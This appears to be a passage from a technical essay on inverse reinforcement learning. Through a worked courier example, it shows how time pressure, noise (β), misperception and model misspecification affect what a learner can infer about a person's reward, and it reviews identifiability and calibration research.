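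The deadline applied only to the participant's decision, and an imagined precaution takes the same effort whether someone has ten seconds or ten minutes to choose it. Effortful precautions are often slow, so the result could be a sound response to scarce time if participants imagined that the person in the scenario was also in a hurry. Otherwise, a change in the time or effort needed to be safe cannot explain the result. It is more likely that participants used a simpler way of deciding, or that how much effort mattered to them changed temporarily.

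### Whether arrival was worth it

Even if hurried people respond sensibly to a deadline, they may give too much weight to meeting it. The courier may take the fast route because arriving by noon seems very important at 11:52, then realize by evening that it wasn't. This differs from misjudging the danger, because the courier could have every fact right.

Impatience may be one source of such overvaluation. In *Impatience and time pressure*, 48 people watched films from a driver's viewpoint that ended with the car having to stop, and rated their impatience as they waited. Half had first imagined being short of time. Impatience was an agitated, unpleasant state, and time pressure influenced it. If a courier speeds partly to escape that feeling, the benefit ends on arrival, while an injury could last for years. But the relief is still a benefit, and the participants did not have to choose how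 much danger to accept for it.

Drivers' responses in Huang and colleagues' experiment seem to offer more direct evidence. The researchers told the drivers, along with 67 other men who had only filled in a questionnaire, that aggressive driving had not reduced the time spent near traffic lights. About 85% of the drivers and 68% of the others then said they would drive aggressively less often or avoid it.

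However, aggressive driving had saved the drivers about two minutes overall, or 12% of the trip. Feedback that emphasised the lights may have led some of them to underestimate this gain. Those who learned something true corrected a belief about how much time rushing saves, which is different from deciding that the time wasn't worth the risk. The drivers were also only stating an intention, and they stated it to the people who had just told them that rushing didn't work.

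People also still treat lateness as a reason for speeding after they have done it. Fitzpatrick and colleagues cite a US survey of 6,144 households in which "I'm late" was the most common explanation for speeding, with 35% of responses. This may be partly an excuse, but we wouldn't expect it if most people looked back on their hurry as a mistake.

Asking couriers to choose their routes a day ahead, knowing the deadline, the hazards and the penalty, would give better evidence. Suppose the penalty is only 1 and the safe route is certain to be late. Under the calm courier's weights, the safe route still scores higher, at −13 against −14 for the fast route. If the same courier takes the fast route on most such trips as noon approaches, noise alone cannot explain it, though habit or misjudged danger still could.

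Asking people again afterwards would help, provided the researchers asked about both good trips and near misses, since people may regret a reasonable risk just because it turned out badly. A courier's willingness to pay for a speed limiter that stays on even when a parcel is late would be stronger evidence than regret, because it costs the courier money. It would not settle whether the calm judgement or the hurried one should count.

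## What choices alone can and cannot separate

More trips on the same two roads would measure the courier's 73% more precisely but would not show whether noise, error, preference or lateness caused it. Choices between other roads can rule out some of these explanations. Others predict the same behaviour in every choice the courier could face, so no amount of choice data can separate them.

A quantity is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of a given kind would determine it.

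### Only the product of β and the weights shows

For the courier's two routes, the Boltzmann model gives

log-odds of the safe route = β × (3 × hazard weight − 4 × time weight)

Because β multiplies both weights, the choices depend only on two products, β × hazard weight and β × time weight, which we can call the effective weights. The calm courier has an effective hazard weight of 2 and an effective time weight of 1. A courier with a β of 0.5 and true weights of 4 and 2 has the same effective weights, and so would make every choice with the same probabilities. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity for players in a game, where we cannot tell a highly rational player with little at stake from a highly irrational one with a lot at stake.

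Each pair of routes gives one equation, so finding the two effective weights takes two suitably different pairs. Dividing one effective weight by the other then cancels β and leaves the trade-off ratio. From unlimited calm choices, we can therefore learn that the courier would give up two minutes to avoid a unit of hazard, but we can't learn β or the size of the weights. A robot choosing between known routes needs only the ratio, since multiplying both weights by the same positive number never changes which route is best.

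If the weights are the same on hurried trips as on calm trips, both effective weights shrink by the same factor, the hurried β divided by the calm β. The learner can then estimate this ratio from the choices. If the weights may also have changed, the hurried trips only yield a second pair of effective weights, and the learner has to decide whether the difference from the calm pair comes from the weights, β or both.

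### Solving the courier example

A 73% share for the safe route corresponds to log-odds of 1. Halving β produces this share, but so does lowering the hazard weight from 2 to 1.67 or raising the time weight from 1 to 1.25.

It helps to observe choices between a second pair of routes that take equal time and have hazards of 1 and 2. Time cancels out, so the log-odds of choosing the less hazardous route equal the effective hazard weight.

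| What changes under pressure | Effective time weight | Effective hazard weight | Trade-off ratio | Safe route, original pair | Less hazardous route, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (calm courier) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| β halves | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 73% | 73% |
| Hazard weight falls to 1.67 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 73% | 84% |
| Time weight rises to 1.25 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.6 | 73% | 88% |

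So if only one thing has changed, the learner can tell which from the second pair, though it may take many trips. If the true figure is 84%, the learner needs about 90 hurried trips on that pair, on average, to favour 84% over 73% by 20 to 1, and about 440 to favour it over 88% by the same odds.

If several things can change at once, the labels in the first column may be wrong. The 84% also fits a courier whose β has fallen by a sixth and whose time weight has risen by a fifth. The 88% also fits a courier whose β has risen to 1.25 and whose hazard weight has fallen to 1.6. The two pairs still establish the trade-off ratio. No change in β can make that ratio fall from 2 to 1.67, but these choices can't show whether danger now matters less or time now matters more.

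### More noise, or caring less about everything

The second row of the table would look the same if both weights had halved instead of β, meaning that the courier now cares half as much about time and half as much about danger. Choices between routes that differ only in minutes and hazard cannot distinguish these two explanations.

This hardly matters for planning routes, because both have a trade-off ratio of 2, but it starts to matter when the choice also involves something else, such as pay. Suppose each euro has a weight of 1, and the courier can choose between two jobs that are equally long and hazardous, but one pays 2 euros more. The calm courier takes the better-paid job 88% of the time. A noisier courier takes it 73% of the time, while one who has stopped caring about time and danger, but not about money, still takes it 88% of the time.

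Some ambiguity remains, since the 73% also fits a courier who cares half as much about time, danger and money. Adding more features would not remove it, because the courier could care half as much about those too. This doesn't affect what a system should do if it serves only this courier. But if the system adds up the interests of several people, halving all the courier's weights would halve the courier's influence on a decision that also affects the customer.

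### Testing for a difference in scale

Econometricians call the overall size of the effective weights the scale. In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published what is now a standard test of whether two sets of choices differ only in scale. The analyst compares the fit of two models. In the first, calm and hurried choices share one set of weights but may differ in scale. In the second, each condition has its own effective weights, which adds K − 1 parameters if there are K weights. If the weights really are shared, twice the difference in log-likelihood should follow a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. If the test does not reject shared weights, a second test checks whether the scales differ.

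In the table's cases, the shared weights would pass when β halves, because both effective weights fall by half. Given enough trips, they would fail when only the hazard weight falls, because its effective weight drops by a sixth while the other doesn't change. Passing is weak evidence if there are few hurried trips, and no evidence if the data contain only one pair of routes, because a change of scale can then fit any shift that stays on the same side of 50%. A courier who cares less about both minutes and danger would also pass just as easily as a noisy one.

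The test requires the analyst to know which choices people made under pressure. Some researchers have tried to separate scale from taste without this information, by modeling how people differ from one another. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes the view behind this work, which is that much of the apparent variation in consumers' tastes is variation in scale, meaning that some people choose more randomly than others. The paper develops a model with both kinds of variation and compares it with simpler ones on 10 data sets.

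Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that trying to separate the two is misguided. Suppose half of all couriers have effective weights of 2 and 1 on two attributes, and the other half have 1 and 0.5. The second group may be careless, or may care less about both attributes. A model that lets the two effective weights vary together across people already covers both possibilities. Adding a separate random term for scale can improve the fit, but only because it lets the distribution of effective weights take more shapes, so the better fit doesn't show that the term measures carelessness.

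This objection to letting β vary mostly doesn't apply to the hurry model, because Hess and Rose explicitly exempt models that tie scale to measured features of the person or the situation, such as a recorded deadline. They warn that unmodelled differences in taste can still appear in these models as differences in scale. If pressure made some couriers more cautious and others bolder, for instance, fitting one set of weights to everyone might produce a lower β. They also think that measurements beyond the choices themselves could separate taste from scale, and response times are an obvious candidate.

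### When a preference parameter changes the scale too

In the courier's reward, raising the hazard weight always makes the safe route more likely. The Basel experiments on gambles used a value formula with the same property. Many economists instead use curved utility functions, and with these the usual noise models can rank people's risk aversion in the wrong order.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, consider a choice between a certain $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with a 10% chance and $1 otherwise. An amount z has utility z^(1 − ω) / (1 − ω), where a higher ω means more aversion to risk. Someone who chose without noise would take the gamble only if ω were below 0.19. Putting these utilities into the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 gives the following shares.

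| Risk aversion (ω) | Share choosing the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.19 | about 50% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 39% |

Beyond an ω of about 0.75, more risk-averse people take the gamble more often, because ω also changes the scale of the utilities. At an ω of 3, every amount from $1 upwards has a utility between −0.5 and 0. The two options therefore can't differ by more than 0.5, and the same amount of noise brings the choice closer to 50/50. A person who takes the gamble 33% of the time could have an ω of 2 or of about 0.32.

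Time pressure makes this worse. Suppose someone has an ω of 0.75, and a deadline halves their β without changing their preferences. They then gamble 35% of the time instead of 22%. An analyst who holds β at 1 could attribute the increase to a fall in ω to about 0.31 and conclude that hurry makes people bolder, or to a rise in ω to about 2.2 and conclude that it makes them much more timid.

Wilcox (2011), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, had already shown that a higher estimated risk aversion need not mean fewer risky choices in such models. His remedy, contextual utility, measures a difference in utility against the range of outcomes on offer. Apesteguia and Ballester show that the problem is much more widespread than his examples suggest, and that contextual utility doesn't solve it for gambles with more than three possible outcomes. They prefer to put the noise into the preference,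 so that a person's ω varies randomly from one choice to the next and the person takes the gamble whenever ω is below 0.19. Under this model, higher average risk aversion always means fewer gambles.

The choice of noise model affects estimates from real data. Using data from 253 people, Apesteguia and Ballester estimated a risk-aversion coefficient (ω) of 0.66 with the usual noise model and 0.75 with theirs. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. Estimates of impatience barely differed between the two models.

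However, a model with noise only in ω predicts that nobody ever picks a dominated gamble, because no value of ω makes one attractive. Hurried participants in Basel sometimes did pick one. To account for this, a learner would need to add a separate chance of a slip, and it would again have to specify how that chance depends on time.

### A hazard the courier only partly notices

A learner can mistake an underestimated hazard for a lower hazard weight, as an earlier example showed, and more choices need not correct the mistake. Suppose a hurried courier still has a hazard weight of 2, but registers only 83% (five sixths) of the hazard on any road. The courier then acts on

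β × 2 × (5/6 × hazard) = β × 1.67 × hazard

A courier who sees all of the hazard, but whose weight on it has fallen to 1.67, acts on the same quantity. Both couriers choose the safe route on 73% of trips in the original pair and the less hazardous route on 84% of trips in the second pair. Their choice rates would also match on any other pair of routes defined by minutes and hazard. This ambiguity is worse than the one about scale because it affects the trade-off ratio.

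Which explanation is true also affects what a robot should do. If the courier overlooked some of the danger, the right ratio is still 2, and the robot should take the 9-minute detour from the first section. If the courier really minds danger less and the robot is meant to serve the courier's priorities, avoiding that hazard is worth only 8.3 minutes, so the robot should stay on the direct road.

A misperception that varies from place to place affects choices in more detectable ways, but these effects also have two possible explanations. If the courier overlooks the danger at one junction and nowhere else, a single hazard weight won't fit all the trips. A learner could conclude that the courier misjudges that junction or likes driving through it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route choice, warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints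 when the model leaves out part of the person's situation.

If an analyst knew the courier's hazard weight, they could use the same choices to infer how much of the hazard the courier had noticed. Rawat and Rust point out that this kind of inference is sometimes possible. A tennis server, for example, plausibly earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With reasonable restrictions on the form the server's beliefs can take, an analyst can use the server's choices to infer what the server believes about the chances of each shot. Nobody knows a courier's reward this well, and it is what the analyst was trying to learn.

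### Rewards that move along the route

Sequential choices add an ambiguity that exists even when the learner knows β, the person perceives everything correctly, and the data are unlimited. Attach any number Φ to each state, and change the reward for each step as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

With no discounting (γ = 1), setting Φ to 5 on a bridge and 0 everywhere else gives the courier a bonus of 5 for reaching the bridge and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. The two cancel on any trip that crosses the bridge, so the courier's choices stay the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the general result that a person's behaviour identifies the reward only up to an arbitrary Φ of this kind.

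Choice probabilities alone cannot determine every reward. A map with 100 forks and 3 actions at each has 300 separate rewards, but the 3 choice probabilities at each fork must add up to 1, so the data supply only 200 independent numbers. Econometricians often close the gap by fixing the reward of one action in each state. The courier's learner instead assumes that only minutes and hazard matter, so it cannot represent a bonus for the bridge unless that bonus happens to be a combination of those two features.

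Observing the person in several environments can also reduce this ambiguity, a result that Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit to Cao and colleagues (2021). This approach depends on knowing how the person turns a reward into actions.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens without that knowledge. They imagine a learner that is given a description of what a person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. The learner must split this behaviour into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's errors and biases.

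Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed behaviour. Unlike the ambiguity about the bonus on the bridge, this one remains when the learner watches the person in more environments, because the planner may ignore the reward there too.

A learner that prefers simple explanations can still end up with an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a reward and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both, and some absurd explanations are among the shortest. In one, the courier wants nothing and just follows a script. In another, the courier wants to do exactly what they do at every moment and never makes a mistake. Each explanation needs a program for the behaviour plus a few extra lines. No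 explanation can be much shorter, because any reward and planner that reproduce the behaviour already amount to a program for it.

Even if the true explanation is the most compact way to generate the behaviour, a false one can be almost as compact and fit the data equally well. Suppose the shortest program for the courier's trips uses weights of 1 and 2, and a β that halves under pressure. A slightly longer program could run this one and treat whatever it outputs as what the courier wants, which would count every hurried mistake as a preference.

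A reversed reward can also produce the same choices. If the courier has weights of −1 and −2, they want delay and danger, and if they also have a β of −1, they tend to choose what they like least. The minus signs cancel in the product, so the courier behaves exactly as before. The extra signs add almost nothing to the length of the program, so a preference for simplicity can't separate a reward from its opposite.

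Program length depends on the computer language, and the results hold only for languages that can express operations like negation briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with qualitative support, that a sensible account of a person is much longer than the absurd ones, since it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. Even if this conjecture is false, simplicity can't single out the sensible account, because the account with the reversed reward is about as simple.

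### What a restriction buys

The theorem allows every conceivable planner, so it doesn't show that learning from people is hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". They conclude that a learner needs beliefs that observation alone cannot supply, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. People presumably share such assumptions, because they often agree when someone else has made a mistake.

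Even the very modest assumption that β is positive rules out the courier who wants danger. The next table shows what we could learn from unlimited choices between suitable routes as the assumptions get stronger.

| Assumptions about the courier | What choices determine |
|---|---|
| Any planner is possible | Nothing about the reward |
| Boltzmann choice, β above 0, correct perception, one condition | The trade-off ratio |
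| The same, in calm and hurried conditions, with weights free to change | A trade-off ratio for each condition |
| The same, with shared weights | Also the ratio of hurried to calm β |
| The same, with the size of one weight known in advance | Also each β, and the other weight |

But if an assumption is false, the learner will be wrong, and possibly very confident. Suppose the courier's hazard weight has fallen to 1.67, and the learner assumes shared weights. With only the original pair of routes, it will conclude that β has halved and that the ratio is still 2. The second pair would expose the error, because the learner would expect 73% and see 84%.

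The data can therefore rule out a restriction, but they can't distinguish between restrictions that fit equally well. After seeing 84%, a learner may let the hazard weight change, or keep the weight fixed and let attention to hazard change, and both versions will always predict the trips equally well. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with planning, and their assumption that all planning depths share one reward is such a restriction.

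People do not all agree on the right assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people contradict the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A designer who decides that a hurried courier "overlooked" a danger is making the same kind of judgement, even if it is hard to see in a formula.

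### A wrong β, and a β that varies from place to place

Any practical model of the courier will be somewhat wrong, a problem known as misspecification. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors a learner can tolerate. The analysis assumes unlimited data and counts an error as tolerable if the learned reward still ranks every possible policy correctly from best to worst.

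Under the Boltzmann model, the learner still gets the ranking right if it has the wrong value of β, but not if it makes any other error. A wrong β preserves the ranking because choices depend only on the product of β and the reward weights. For example, if the true weights are 1 and 2 and β is 0.5, a learner that assumes β is 1 will infer weights of 0.5 and 1. Both weights are halved, so their order stays the same.

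That need not contradict the earlier guidance from Bajgar and colleagues that it is safer to underestimate β, because their simulations used few demonstrations. The weight that β gives to each choice matters much more with few demonstrations than with unlimited data.

The theorem assumes a single β for the whole environment, so its tolerance for a wrong β doesn't extend to a β that varies by state, which is the case that matters for hurry. Suppose the courier passes two forks on every trip. At the quiet fork, β is 1 and the better road is better by 2. At the busy fork, β is 0.5 and the better road is better by 3. A learner that assumes β = 1 everywhere, and can assign any reward to any road, will infer advantages of 2 at the quiet fork and 1.5 at the busy one. It will therefore rank a mistake at the quiet fork as worse, when a mistake at the busy fork is actually worse. A robot that relied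 on this ranking, with only enough computing time to be careful at one fork, would choose the quiet one.

Skalse and Abate also show a weaker guarantee, that the Boltzmann learner still finds the best policy if the person's most likely action in each state is the best one. Both forks meet this condition, as do ordinary trembling-hand errors. A hurried person's habit or short planning horizon breaks the condition if it makes them choose the worse road more than half the time.

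The inferred reward is more sensitive to errors about how far ahead a person looks. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) found that, for the standard models, even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a badly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward. The 2024 result is a worst case over all possible rewards, and a learner with only two weights to estimate may do much better.

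Both guarantees for a wrong β also apply only to the environment where the learner collected its data. If the robot will work on other maps, the learner needs to restrict the reward, for instance to weights on minutes and hazard. But then a β that varies by state can distort the trade-off ratio. Suppose the courier always meets the original pair of routes when calm (β = 1) and the second pair when hurried (β = 0.5). The log-odds are 2 and 1, and a learner that assumes β = 1 throughout will infer a ratio of 4. If the pairs are swapped, the learner will infer 1.6, and its robot will not take the 9-minute detour.

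To fix this, the learner needs to know which trips were hurried and to see at least one pair of routes in both conditions. If each pair appears in only one condition, the learner has two log-odds from which to infer three unknowns: the two effective weights in the calm condition and the ratio of the βs. If the courier meets the original pair on both calm and hurried days, its log-odds of 2 and 1 show that β has halved, provided the weights are the same in both conditions. The learner can then correct the second pair's log-odds and recover the true ratio of 2.

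## Fitting a reward when noise varies with pressure

If the data show which trips were hurried and include some of the same choices with and without hurry, a learner can estimate the courier's weights and β together. The method is a small extension of ordinary reward learning, and it assumes that hurry changes β but not the weights.

### The joint fit, step by step

Each trip first needs a label c for its pressure, such as 0 for calm and 1 for hurried. The label should describe the time available to think, while any penalty for lateness belongs in the reward as a feature.

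Next, the analyst has to fix the size of the weights, because the analyst can estimate only their product with β from choices. The analyst can set the time weight to 1, which makes the hazard weight equal to the trade-off ratio, or set the length of the weight vector, √(time weight² + hazard weight²), to 1. Under the second option, the calm courier's weights of 1 and 2 become 0.45 and 0.89, and β rises from 1 to 2.24, which keeps the products the same.

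Both options give the same predictions, and the same ratio of hurried to calm β, if the two conditions share their weights. The ratio can differ between the options if the analyst fits separate weights to each condition. Suppose pressure lowers the hazard weight from 2 to 1.67 and changes nothing else. β stays the same if the time weight is fixed at 1, but appears to fall by 13% if the length of the weight vector is fixed at 1.

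The analyst then writes down the probability of all the observed choices as a function of the unknowns. With β(c) = exp(b − ηc), the log-likelihood is

sum over trips of [β(c) × value of chosen route − log of the sum of exp(β(c) × value of route) over available routes]

Each route's value uses the same weights on minutes and hazard for every trip. Fixing the time weight at 1 leaves three numbers to estimate: the hazard weight, b and η.

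Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values that maximize this sum. With two conditions and two routes per choice, the analyst can do most of the fitting with ordinary logistic regression. The analyst guesses the ratio of hurried to calm β, multiplies the minutes and hazards on hurried trips by that guess, and runs one regression on all the trips. The analyst repeats this for many guesses and keeps the guess whose regression has the highest likelihood.

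Suppose the data contain 100 calm and 100 hurried trips for each of the two pairs of routes from the last section. The 95% interval for the ratio of the βs is roughly 0.3 to 0.7, around a true value of 0.5. The trade-off ratio has a margin of about ±0.35, compared with ±0.43 from the calm trips alone. So the hurried trips help, though each adds slightly less than half as much information as a calm one.

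A Bayesian fit adds a prior for each unknown and produces a range of plausible values. A simple sampler starts from a guess and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts any change that raises the posterior probability, and accepts a change that lowers it with probability equal to the new posterior probability divided by the old. Over a long run, the sampler visits each combination of weights and βs in proportion to its posterior probability.

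Sequential tasks are harder because the learner must turn each proposed reward into Q-values before it can compute the likelihood. Bajgar and colleagues avoid solving this planning problem repeatedly. Their method, QVIRL, estimates a distribution over the optimal Q-values and works backwards to the reward, which takes one step:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state)

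If the hurried courier values actions as the calm one does and only chooses among them less reliably, the learner can use the same Q-values for both and multiply them by a different β for each. In the usual form of maximum-entropy IRL, β also affects the values of the states, so the learner has to compute the Q-values separately for each level of pressure.

The last step is to test the fit at a level of pressure it did not use. Suppose β is 1 at c = 0 and 0.5 at c = 1. The exponential curve predicts a β of 0.25 at c = 2, so the courier should take the safe route on 62% of trips in the original pair. A straight line through the same two points predicts a β of 0 and a safe-route share of 50%. If the exponential curve is right, about 100 trips at c = 2 would favour it by 20 to 1, on average. Holding back random trips at c = 0 and c = 1 would not test the curve's shape, because both the exponential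 and the straight line pass through those points.

Interpolation is a weaker test. If the analyst fits the model at c = 0 and c = 2 and predicts c = 1, the two curves give 73% and 78%, and telling them apart would take about 500 trips. Any level the analyst holds back should include several pairs of routes, because the model could predict one pair correctly even if the trade-off ratio had changed.

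### What a single β does to mixed data

Suppose a company's calm trips all involve choices between roads that differ only in time, while its hurried trips all involve choices between roads that differ only in hazard. The true weights are 1 on time and 2 on hazard, and β is 1 when calm and 0.5 when hurried.

The calm choices give an effective time weight of 1 × 1 = 1, and the hurried choices give an effective hazard weight of 0.5 × 2 = 1. A learner that pools the trips and assumes β = 1 throughout estimates both weights as 1, which is half the true value for hazard. Its robot would accept a detour of at most 5 minutes to avoid 5 units of hazard, so it would refuse the 9-minute detour that the courier would take. More data of the same kind would make the learner more confident in these wrong weights.

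Letting β vary does not rescue this dataset, because every row below fits the choices equally well.

| Assumed β on hurried trips | Time weight | Hazard weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

Maximum likelihood cannot distinguish between the rows, and a Bayesian sampler would spread its samples across them as its prior allows. This is still better than the pooled fit, because the analyst can see from the wide posterior that the data cannot determine which row is right. Some calm choices between roads that differ in hazard would determine it.

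Assuming a constant β does much less harm when both conditions contain the same choices in the same proportions. Suppose half the trips are calm and half are hurried, and each condition includes a pair of roads that differ by 1 minute and a pair that differ by 1 unit of hazard. Across both conditions, the courier takes the faster road on 68% of trips with the first pair and the less hazardous road on 81% of trips with the second. A learner that assumes one β infers a trade-off ratio of 1.93, which is close enough to 2 for the robot to take the detour.

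The inferred ratio is less accurate if the stakes differ greatly between pairs. If the roads in the second pair differ by 3 units of hazard, the courier chooses the worse road on 0.25% of calm trips and 4.7% of hurried ones. Nearly all the mistakes come from the hurried trips, so the pooled choices look almost as noisy as hurried ones. The inferred ratio drops to 1.65, and the robot refuses the detour. Fitting separate βs for calm and hurried trips would recover the ratio of 2 from the same data.

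### When nobody recorded the pressure

If the company did not record which trips were hurried, the learner has to average over the possibilities. The probability of a trip becomes

P(calm) × P(choices on the trip, given calm β) + P(hurried) × P(choices on the trip, given hurried β)

A standard way to fit such a model is to use the current estimates of the weights and βs to calculate how likely each trip is to have been hurried, then re-estimate the weights and βs using those probabilities. The learner repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

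Hidden pressure can be inferred only if it leaves some trace in the data. Suppose every trip has one fork, where the better road's reward is always higher by 2. Couriers take the better road 81% of the time if trips are an even mix of calm and hurried, but also if every trip has a β of 0.71, so the two cases can't be told apart. With several forks per trip, mistakes cluster within trips, because a courier who is hurried at one fork is probably hurried at the next. A trip with 3 mistakes at 10 such forks is about 3 times as likely under the hurried β as under the calm one, while a trip with no mistakes is about 6 times as likely under the calm β.

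But whether a choice counts as a mistake depends on the weights, which the learner is estimating at the same time. A trip with several fast, dangerous choices could come from a hurried courier or from one who cares less about danger. If the learner assumes shared weights, it will attribute such trips to β as far as it can. Evidence other than the choices, such as the number of parcels left or the minutes until the next one is due, makes the labels less dependent on the estimated weights.

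Imperfect labels still help, but they make hurry seem less disruptive than it is, so the learner gives hurried choices too much weight. If one label in five is wrong in each condition, the estimated ratio of hurried to calm β in the original pair is 0.67, when the true ratio is 0.5.

Robots that predict people's movements have a similar problem in real time. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac and colleagues, 2018), the robot updates a probability distribution over β as it watches someone move. If the person departs from the expected path, lower values of β become more likely, so the predictions spread out and the robot leaves more room.

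This works for avoiding collisions because the robot does not need to know why its predictions failed. The person may be careless, or may be walking to a door missing from the robot's model. A reward learner that used the same estimate to measure hurry would discount the choices that its current reward explains badly, even though some of them are evidence that the reward is wrong.

### How much harm a wrong β does

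Ghosal and colleagues tested how a wrong β affects reward learning in simulated gridworlds where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. They estimated β from calibration tasks, using four known rewards and five pieces of feedback for each. They then gave a robot five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward. They measured how much reward the robot lost by acting on what it had learned with the fitted β, with a default of 1 and with the true β.

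When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted β did much better than the default and about as well as the true value. Three short proofs help explain why overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. If the person never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes. A higher assumed β makes the learner more confident by concentrating its belief on fewer rewards. And if the person makes a mistake, its probability under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

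Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. A fitted β helped when the person was short-sighted or attended mainly to the most intense moment of a trip, but a learner with an exact model of the bias often did much better. Fitting β did not help when the person was too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. For optimism, the best-fitting β varied widely across rewards, so a value learned on a calibration task was a poor guide to the next. With extreme short-sightedness, the best-fitting β was stable across rewards, but the learner still could not recover the right reward because all the candidates fitted about equally well.

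Their study of real people had only seven participants. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, using deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. They used four rewards to estimate β and the fifth to test it. Fitting β improved learning from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, where people were close to optimal. The study supports measuring β under the conditions in which people give feedback, but it doesn't show how much hurry lowers β, because the difficulty came from the controls rather than a deadline.

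When β was low, simulated comparisons were also more informative than demonstrations, even with the same β for both. A demonstrator can produce any of a large number of trajectories, many of which reveal little about the reward, while a comparison offers only two, which the learner can choose carefully. If hurried trips are very noisy, asking couriers to compare two recorded routes may be a better use of their time than collecting more trips.

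Sensitivity tests by Bajgar and colleagues support the same conclusion. They used four values of β, ranging from nearly random to nearly optimal behaviour, and tested every pairing of learner's β and demonstrator's β. They repeated this with 30 random seeds, and with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. The score was the difference between the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner gave to the best action in new states.

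Slightly underestimating β was generally safer, but getting close to the true value mattered more as the number of demonstrations grew. The score measures how well the learner predicts actions, which is not quite the same as whether it has the right reward. Bajgar and colleagues leave estimating β along with the Q-values to future work.

The advice to guess low applies to a single β for the whole dataset, not to the ratio of hurried to calm β. In the company's divided data, setting the hurried β too low, at 0.25, doubles the hazard weight and makes the robot too cautious. If the calm choices had differed only in hazard and the hurried ones only in time, the same error would double the time weight instead. The trade-off ratio would then fall to 1, and the robot would take too many risks.

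### When a known error is useful

Mistakes can also carry information. A courier who never errs takes the safe route every time whether the hazard weight is 1.5 or 2, so a learner cannot tell the two weights apart from these trips. A courier with β = 1 takes the safe route 62% of the time if the weight is 1.5 and 88% of the time if it is 2. A learner that knows β can therefore infer the strength of the preference from how often the courier errs.

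Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this effect with eight kinds of simulated irrationality, including noise, short-sightedness and optimism. They created 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible rewards, and gave the learner an exact model of the simulated person. Some degree of irrationality led to better inference than perfect rationality did for every kind except a distortion in how people value gains and losses.

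The same effect appeared in a simulated driving task with four possible rewards. When the driver planned 7 steps ahead, all four rewards led to much the same merge between two cars, so the learner found out almost nothing about which reward the driver had. When the driver planned only 3 steps ahead, a strong preference for speed led it to overtake by going off the road, while other preferences still led it to merge. The learner then resolved about half of its initial uncertainty. In principle, couriers who plan less far ahead when hurried could reveal priorities that don't show in their behavior when they are calm.

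The benefit depends on the learner having roughly the right model. When Chan and colleagues instead had the learner treat every simulated person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its inferences worsened by far more than they had differed between kinds of irrationality. Some were worse than keeping the prior and ignoring the behaviour. For example, when a short-sighted person headed for a small nearby reward, the learner overestimated that reward's value.

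A rough model of the irrationality was often enough to avoid most of this damage. Learners that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong degree usually did much better than the Boltzmann learner, and so did learners that modelled short-sightedness with the wrong formula. The Boltzmann learner may have done badly partly because its β was fixed, since Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β reduces the harm from some of the same biases. The researchers knew exactly which bias was present in both sets of simulations, but nobody knows this about a hurried courier. A learner that wrongly assumes short-sightedness could treat risks that the courier meant to take as mistakes.

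### Methods that already let β vary

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets β depend on the state. The model gives each trajectory a probability proportional to

exp(−sum over states of β(s) × cost(s))

Both β(s) and the cost are weighted sums of the same features. With only one person, swapping the two sets of weights would not change any prediction, so the learner cannot identify which set describes the costs and which describes the person's reliability. Lerner's solution is to observe several people who share one reward but differ in their β(s). Calm and hurried trips by one courier could be used instead. However, the solution may fail if everyone becomes unreliable in the same places, because they then share a pattern of reliability as well as the reward.

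The formula also handles hurry oddly, because a low β makes the costs in a place count for less instead of making choices there noisier. Suppose the fast route runs through busy streets where β is 0.5, and the safe route through quiet ones where β is 1. The fast route's cost of 14 then counts as 7, while the safe route's cost of 12 counts in full, so the model predicts that the courier will take the fast route 99% of the time. Setting one β for the whole trip, or a separate one for the choice at each fork, avoids this.

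Lerner reports that the method recovered the right parameters in a small gridworld with simulated people. But Lerner did not complete the main experiments, which would have used recordings of 88 people playing a cooking game to test whether the learned reward carries over better than one learned with a constant β.

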